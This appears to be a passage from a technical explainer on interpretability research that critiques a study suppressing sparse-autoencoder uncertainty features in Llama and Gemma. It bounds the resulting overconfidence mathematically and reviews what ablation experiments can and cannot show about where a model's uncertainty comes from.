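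Not all pure uncertainty features are essential, although the paper describes them that way. In Llama, zeroing any one of 63 features, out of 160 tested, reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. Zeroing all 63 together cut average entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy.

The main result comes from zeroing the confounded features. In Llama, 55 of the 102 passed the same screening. Zeroing all 55 on the other half of the questions cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, or about 77 more right answers out of 7,021. Zeroing 55 random features, screened in the same way, left entropy at 0.818 and accuracy at 62.0%. In Gemma, zeroing 39 confounded features cut entropy from 0.529 to 0.278 and raised accuracy from 67.7% to 67.9%. When Teplica and colleagues removed whole parts of layers, accuracy and confidence often fell together, whereas this more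 selective ablation raised confidence with little change in accuracy.

Patel and colleagues present this as an improvement, with better accuracy and 75% lower entropy. But lower entropy is an improvement only if the model's answers are correct often enough to justify the extra confidence.

### What the fall in entropy implies for calibration

The paper does not measure calibration after suppression, but its averages for entropy and accuracy are enough to calculate limits on overconfidence. The calculation below is not in the paper.

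Let p be the probability of the most likely of the four answers, and H the entropy in natural units (nats). Then

p ≥ 1 − H / (2 ln 2)

If p is at least one half, we can merge the other three answers into one. Merging can't raise entropy, so H is at least the entropy of a two-way split between p and 1 − p. That entropy is ln 2 when p is one half and zero when p is 1, and in between it lies above the straight line 2 ln 2 × (1 − p). If p is less than one half, every answer has a probability of at most p, so H is at least −ln p, which lies above the same line. Rearranging gives the bound in both cases.

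Because the bound is linear in H, it also holds for averages. Llama's average entropy of 0.205 after suppression means its top answer had an average probability of at least 1 − 0.205 / 1.386, or 85.2%. Its accuracy was 63.0%, so it was overconfident by at least 22 points. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least 0.22.

An upper limit comes from the opposite extreme. For a given p, entropy is highest when the other three answers share the remaining probability equally:

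H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln 3

The right-hand side is concave in p, so the inequality also holds for the averages of H and p. Before suppression, Llama's average entropy was 0.824, so its average top probability was at most 75.6%. Its accuracy was 61.9%, so it was overconfident by at most 14 points.

| Model | Features zeroed | Accuracy | Average entropy | Average top probability | Overconfidence, in points |
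|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 61.9% | 0.824 | 41% to 76% | −21 to 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 confounded | 63.0% | 0.205 | 85% to 96% | 22 to 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 67.7% | 0.529 | 62% to 87% | −6 to 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 confounded | 67.9% | 0.278 | 80% to 94% | 12 to 27 |

Llama's two ranges don't overlap, so suppression must have raised its overconfidence by at least 8 points, and possibly by much more. Gemma was overconfident by at least 12 points after suppression, but it could have been overconfident by up to 19 points before, so we can't tell from these figures whether its calibration got worse.

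The same applies to Llama's 63 pure uncertainty features. Zeroing them left an average entropy of about 0.44, which implies an average top probability of at least 68% and overconfidence of at least 6 points. The original model may already have been overconfident by more than 6 points. The published figures therefore show that removing the confounded features worsens Llama's calibration, but they don't show this for the features that track uncertainty alone.

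The calculation assumes that confidence means the top probability among the four answers, that the model gives the most probable answer, and that the entropy and accuracy averages come from the same questions. The paper's description supports all three assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the entropies are in nats, since the paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms. If they are in bits, Llama's overconfidence still increased, from at most 24 points before suppression to at least 27 after it.

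### What the screening rule builds in

Patel and colleagues kept only features that passed two tests on the first half of the questions. Zeroing the feature alone had to reduce average entropy, and it could not reduce accuracy. They also tried each test separately on Llama's 102 confounded features:

| Screening test | Features kept | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | +1.1 points | −0.619 |
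| Accuracy only | 59 | +1.2 points | −0.618 |
| Entropy only | 86 | −10.8 points | −0.603 |

Accuracy therefore stayed stable largely because of how the features were selected. Zeroing any of the 86 features in the last row made the model more confident, but zeroing 31 of them also reduced its accuracy, so the selection rule discarded those. With all 86 zeroed, accuracy fell to 51.1% while the average top probability was at least 84%, so the model was overconfident by at least 33 points. A researcher who removed every feature that seemed to express doubt, without checking accuracy, would have got this overconfident model.

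Testing the final set on separate questions guards against features that passed by luck, but not against a rule that selects for the wrong property. Neither test compares confidence with accuracy, so a feature passes even if removing it raises the average top probability by ten points and accuracy by a tenth of a point. A rule that kept a feature only if zeroing it improved the Brier score would reject such a feature.

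The selection rule explains less of the fall in entropy. Ablating features screened on accuracy alone reduced entropy by almost the same amount, and ablating the random features, which passed the same two tests, had almost no effect. The confounded features seem to have a special role in keeping Llama's answer probabilities spread out.

The features also played that role on other tests. Removing the features chosen on MMLU lowered Llama's entropy by 0.495 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. On RACE, a reading test, it lowered entropy by 0.455 and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The paper gives only the changes on these tests, not the levels, so the bounds can't be calculated. But accuracy gains of less than one point could justify only a very small rise in confidence.

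### Would one temperature undo the damage?

If suppression multiplied the logits by roughly the same number on every question, temperature scaling would undo most of the harm. In the example with logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, multiplying them by about 2.8 cuts entropy by 75% and raises the top answer's probability from 61% to 94%. Suppression in Llama can't have only rescaled the logits, because it changed at least 1% of the top answers, which rescaling would not do.

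More seriously, suppression may have removed different amounts of doubt from different questions, as in the earlier example with an entropy neuron. The confounded features were by definition stronger on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, so they can help identify the errors that are hardest to notice. Patel and colleagues found that three of them, from layer 18, predicted whether the unmodified Llama was right with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for the entropy of its answer probabilities. Using the three features to decide which questions to skip raised accuracy from 62% to 81% on the 53% of questions that remained.

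Zeroing 55 such features could therefore make the answer probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But if the information also reaches the output through other features, the probabilities would still rank the answers about as well as before, although they would be too high. The paper reports no AUROC after suppression, so either could be true.

The researchers could settle much of this by computing two more numbers from the answer probabilities of runs they have already done. One is the AUROC of the suppressed model's entropy, to compare with 0.805. The other is the suppressed model's Brier score in the recalibration test, with temperature scaling as the map.

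## What can an ablation prove about where uncertainty comes from, and what can it not?

Suppose researchers remove a feature from a language model and the model becomes more confident. They might conclude that the feature encodes the model's uncertainty, but this relies on four assumptions:

1. The ablation took away what the feature carried and put nothing misleading in its place.
2. The feature carried uncertainty and not something that often accompanies it, such as the difficulty of the question.
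3. The model uses the feature in this way when nobody intervenes.
4. The uncertainty arises at the feature and does not just pass through it.

Removing a feature may change nothing even if the model normally uses it, because another part of the model can compensate for the loss. The lack of change therefore doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant.

### What replaces the feature

An ablation always puts some value in place of the original activity, and the choice of value determines what the experiment tests.

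| Method | Replacement | Question it answers | How it can leave the normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? | The component may never be near zero |
| Mean ablation | Average over many inputs | What happens without the details of this input? | No real input may produce the average |
| Resample ablation | Value from another input | What happens if the component describes another input? | The value may conflict with the rest of the activity |
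| Steering | Original value plus or minus a chosen amount | Can this direction change the behaviour? | The amount may exceed anything that occurs naturally |

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these methods on one scale. Take a pair of similar inputs, such as a question the model is unsure about and one it is sure about. Let m be the midpoint of the component's two values, Δ the partner's value minus the original value, and v the replacement. The dose is

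λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If a neuron's activity is 4 on the unsure question and 2 on the sure one, zeroing it on the unsure question is a dose of −3, which pushes it well past the value it has when the model is sure. For a sparse feature with values of 4 and 0, zeroing is a dose of −1, so zero is a more natural replacement for features that are usually inactive.

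Mean ablation can also give extreme doses. If the average is 3 and the pair's values are 4 and 3.8, the dose is −9. A researcher who applies the same ablation to every question is therefore testing very different doses on different questions.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when a component's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on grammar tests. The accuracy drops they caused correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models with near-zero averages, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differed from zero.

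Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation can do damage by deleting information about the input or by inserting false information, for example by making the model treat one input as another. They call the second kind of damage spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the component with the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right completion is "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean, and 18% as much as a resampled value. Most of the damage from these three methods was therefore spoofing.

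If a model becomes more confident after zero ablation but not after optimal ablation, the zero itself may have acted as a false signal of certainty. If confidence also rises under optimal ablation, that is better evidence that the model lost information about its uncertainty.

An intervention can combine values that each occur naturally into a state that the model doesn't normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's activity always lies within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found such departures from the model's normal states in three common types of intervention, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders. A departure is harmless if it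 doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

Kumaran and colleagues checked for this problem in their experiments on Gemma's stated confidence. After they intervened at the newline following the answer, the activity had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. This is a weak test, because the activity on two different questions usually had a cosine similarity above 0.997. Their comparison with the next token is more convincing. Patching there moved the activity about as far from normal but recovered none of the lost confidence, so general disruption can't easily explain the 24% recovery at the newline.

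### Features that the autoencoder splits or misses

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well without finding the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones, so an autoencoder might miss a kind of doubt that arises only on rare topics.

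Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and slightly better on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 versus 0.72). A successful ablation therefore doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units. A researcher could repeat the search for uncertainty features with a partly random autoencoder and see whether ablating the features it finds works equally well.

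A feature can also fail to activate where its label suggests it should. In *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also carried the information about its first letter. Ablating the S feature on "short" would do nothing, even though the model uses the word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues found this problem, which they call absorption, in every language-model autoencoder they tested. It happens because training rewards activating fewer features.

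An uncertainty feature could have similar gaps. If a feature for obscure athletes absorbed the model's uncertainty about them, ablating the general uncertainty feature would leave that uncertainty in place. Ablating the athlete feature would remove it, but would also remove information about the topic.

The autoencoder's features may miss some of the model's information. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that much of what autoencoders fail to reconstruct consists of features they haven't learned. Patel and colleagues left this unreconstructed part unchanged, so any information about uncertainty in it would have remained after their ablations.

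The features also depend on how the researchers labelled "uncertain". If a model states without hedging that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu and assigns that answer a probability of 95%, labels based on wording or entropy would both classify the answer as certain, but a label based on correctness would classify it as wrong. The features also depend on the threshold. When Patel and colleagues split questions at the median entropy, the number of Llama features associated with both uncertainty and error grew 4.6-fold, while the number associated with uncertainty alone fell by 54%.

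### Why finding no effect proves little

Suppose a model hedges if either of two features signals doubt. Researchers who remove the features one at a time will find no effect, because the remaining feature still makes the model hedge. Removing both would eliminate the hedging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is a central problem for methods that intervene on a network.

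Other components can also change their contribution after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one had a larger effect on the output. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might teach a model to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads. The amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for what the ablation removed. Ablating an uncertainty feature could therefore have no effect on average but large effects in both directions on individual questions.

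Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much damage self-repair can hide. Three attention heads in GPT-2 Small help it choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing all three changed the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads largely made up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

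To find backups, Gong and colleagues compare each head's importance before and after removing the main heads:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This comparison identified the eight backups among 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665. Researchers could find backups for uncertainty the same way, by removing the known uncertainty features and then looking for other features whose removal affects confidence more than it did before.

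Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which no component needs to switch on. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the judgement, and many later components opposed those neurons even in the intact model. Suppose a feature adds 5 points to the score for hedging, and a later component subtracts 60% of whatever the feature adds, leaving a net contribution of 2 points. Removing the feature also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 2 points instead of 5. The later component is applying the same rule as before, even though it appears to compensate for the removal.

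This theory predicts that a later component's contribution changes linearly with the dose. Of the 81 later components that could respond, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's response range. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because they promote or suppress words related to truth, and tested them on only one kind of judgement. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair has several causes, including the rescaling in LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in their experiments. Under either explanation, the fall in the hedging score understates what the feature contributes.

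An ablation can also have little effect because the same information remains at another token, as in the reasoning model that Kumaran and colleagues tested, or because the output is already too close to its limit to change, which is how Mazzaccara and colleagues explain their unchanged scores. So the model may still use information about correctness even though *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that ablating individual features related to correctness had negligible effects. The paper concludes that this information is spread across many features.

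### Why a rise in confidence is also weak evidence

A feature may respond to something that accompanies uncertainty. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their "pure uncertainty" features could also represent a question's difficulty or subject. If a model is bad at chemistry, for example, a feature for advanced chemistry would be more active when the model is unsure. Removing that feature could raise confidence by making a hard question look easy. Researchers can test for this by comparing questions that have the same subject and similar difficulty but differ in how sure the model is.

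A feature for polite or cautious language could produce "I think" regardless of the model's internal uncertainty. Removing that feature would make the model sound more confident without changing its answer probabilities.

A feature may pass on a signal computed in an earlier layer. If the model estimates its uncertainty in layer 15 and a feature in layer 25 carries the result to the output, ablating the later feature raises confidence just as ablating the source would. To trace the signal back, researchers can ablate earlier components and measure whether the later feature becomes less active.

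LayerNorm creates another problem. Removing any large component roughly at right angles to the rest of the residual stream could scale up the logits, as removing entropy neurons can, even if the component represents something unrelated to doubt, such as the language of the text. Freezing LayerNorm's divisor at its value before the ablation, as Stolfo and colleagues did with entropy neurons, shows how much of the change comes from rescaling.

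### Amnesic probing

A probe can show that a model's activity contains information about uncertainty, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that erases the information and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out the procedure in four steps:

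1. Train a probe to confirm that the information is present.
2. Erase it and measure how much worse the model does at its main task.
3. Erase the same number of random directions and compare the damage.
4. Give the model the erased information again, in the form of correct labels, and check whether its performance recovers.

The original study used a method called INLP to erase grammatical information from BERT, an older language model. INLP repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it relies on. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared it with two more selective methods. Mean projection deletes the differences between the average activity for each class, and LEACE deletes all the information that a linear probe could use while changing the activity as little as possible. BERT predicted the right word 94.1% of the time before erasure, and the table shows its accuracy after each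 type of erasure.

| Information erased | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, accuracy on the first two properties fell sharply, but deleting random directions did even more damage. INLP had removed 779 and 765 directions from a vector with only 768 dimensions, so little of the original activity could have remained. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and deleting that many random directions did almost no damage. Therefore, only the results from mean projection and LEACE show that BERT uses all three kinds of information.

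Researchers could use the same procedure to erase whatever a probe uses to predict whether an answer is correct, and then measure the model's confidence. The result would apply only to information that a linear probe can read, since the model might also store it in a more complicated form. Erasure may also have its largest effect at a different layer from the one where a probe works best. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read that information best in earlier layers.

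### When changing one direction misleads

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching one direction from another input can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers. It is (2, 0) on a question the model is unsure about and (0, 0) on one it is sure about. The first number tracks uncertainty, but later layers don't use it. The second affects how much the model hedges, but it is zero on both questions. Replacing the whole activity on the unsure question with (0, 0) therefore doesn't change how much the model hedges.

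Now suppose researchers patch only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The activity on the unsure question changes from (2, 0) to (1, −1). The second number is now negative, so the model hedges less. The direction appears to carry uncertainty only because it combines a number that the model ignores with one that doesn't respond to uncertainty. Ablating the direction would have the same effect in this example.

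Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a layer of GPT-2 Small that contributes very little to the name task. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

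Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the dispute into a measurement. They compare the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole activity at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of the whole = effect of the direction + effect of the rest

In the example, patching the diagonal direction changes the second number by −1, and patching the direction perpendicular to it changes the number by +1, so patching the whole has no effect on it. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

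In six small models judging movie reviews, patching one direction trained to produce a desired output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as patching the whole final state. Most of the excess disappeared when the directions were trained to match the effect of patching the whole state instead of maximising the effect. Much of the apparent importance of directions trained to produce a desired output therefore comes from the training objective.

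The problem should be smaller for most of the uncertainty directions in earlier experiments, because researchers computed them as differences between averages rather than training them to change the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, under fairly strict conditions, patching such a direction has about the same effect as patching the whole state, but they caution that the numbers don't apply to ablation or steering. Even so, researchers who train a direction or a set of multipliers to change confidence should compare its effect to the effect of replacing the whole state with its value on a similar question the model is sure about.

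### Controls and the explanations they test

| Control | Procedure | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random features | Ablate other features in the same layers that are equally active | Any disturbance of this size raises confidence |
| Several doses | Weaken the feature in steps within its normal range | The effect appears only when activity is abnormal |
| Fixed answers | Have the ablated model rate the original model's answers | Confidence changed because the answers changed |
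| Separate data | Choose the features on some questions and test them on others | The features passed by luck |
| Several readouts | Measure wording, scores, abstention and answer probability | The feature affects only the wording |
| New tasks | Use the same features on different kinds of question | The feature represents a topic or question format |
| Matched temperature | Sharpen the original model's output to the same entropy | The ablation only sharpened the output |

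Random features are a useful comparison only if removing them disturbs the model about as much as removing the chosen ones. In the grammar experiments, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88%, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with which units were chosen. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Their method found the known backups with an AUROC of 0.40 after removing these sets, compared with about 0.94 after removing the main heads. Patel and colleagues zeroed random features too, but this barely changed the entropy, so they did not test whether a disturbance as large as the one from the chosen features would raise confidence.

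If confidence rises steadily as more of a feature is removed, the effect is less likely to come from abnormal activity. This does not show that the feature represents uncertainty, since removing a feature that represents difficulty could produce the same steady rise. A feature that works on new tasks may still depend on something those tasks share with the original one. The features that Patel and colleagues found on MMLU also worked on two other tests, but all three tests use lettered options.

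*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing the whole method on a network that can't contain the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. For uncertainty features, the test would be to randomise a model's weights and repeat the entire search. If the search succeeds just as well, the original result is little evidence of what the model learned.

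### Matching the temperature

An ablation that lowers entropy might do nothing more than sharpen the output, as a lower temperature would. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers the language a model prefers to write in, used a matched control for this reason. It compared the intervention with others that changed entropy by the same amount. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise adjusted the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched that of the original. The same approach works for ablation:

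1. Run the ablated model on a set of questions and compute the average entropy of its answer probabilities.
2. Run the original model on the same questions and record its logits, z.
3. Multiply all these logits by one number, α, and adjust it until the average entropy is the same. This is equivalent to setting the temperature to 1/α.
4. Compare the accuracy, ECE and AUROC of the ablated model and the sharpened original.

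The third step solves

average H(softmax(αz)) = average entropy of the ablated model

where softmax converts logits into probabilities and H is entropy. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) used this method to compare fine-tuned models. Multiplying one model's logits by 1.081 was enough to lower its average entropy from 0.906 to 0.802.

In the earlier example, an entropy neuron halves the logits on harder questions only. If half the questions are harder, we have to multiply all of the original model's logits by 1.45 to match the entropy after ablation.

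| Model | Average entropy | Top probability, easier and harder | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 85% and 61% | 0 | 0.65 |
| Ablated | 0.51 | 85% and 85% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Original, sharpened | 0.51 | 94% and 74% | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The ablated and sharpened models have the same accuracy and almost the same ECE, but only the sharpened one still gives higher probabilities to its more reliable answers. The ablation therefore removed information about which questions were harder, as well as sharpening the output.

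Changing the temperature removes no information, so if AUROC had also matched, there would have been no evidence that the ablation did anything beyond sharpening. Even if these averages match, the models could still differ on individual questions, so researchers should also compare the two models' probabilities question by question.

If removing a feature has the same effect as changing the temperature, the feature may still control confidence. An entropy neuron that scales down all the logits by a constant factor does control confidence, and removing it should look like a temperature change. The match would rule out only the stronger claim that the feature lowers confidence specifically in answers that are more likely to be wrong.

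Sharpening alone could account for Llama's overconfidence after Patel and colleagues zeroed its confounded features. The altered model was overconfident by at least 22 percentage points, and by the same calculation, the original model would be overconfident by at least 23 points if it were sharpened to the same entropy.
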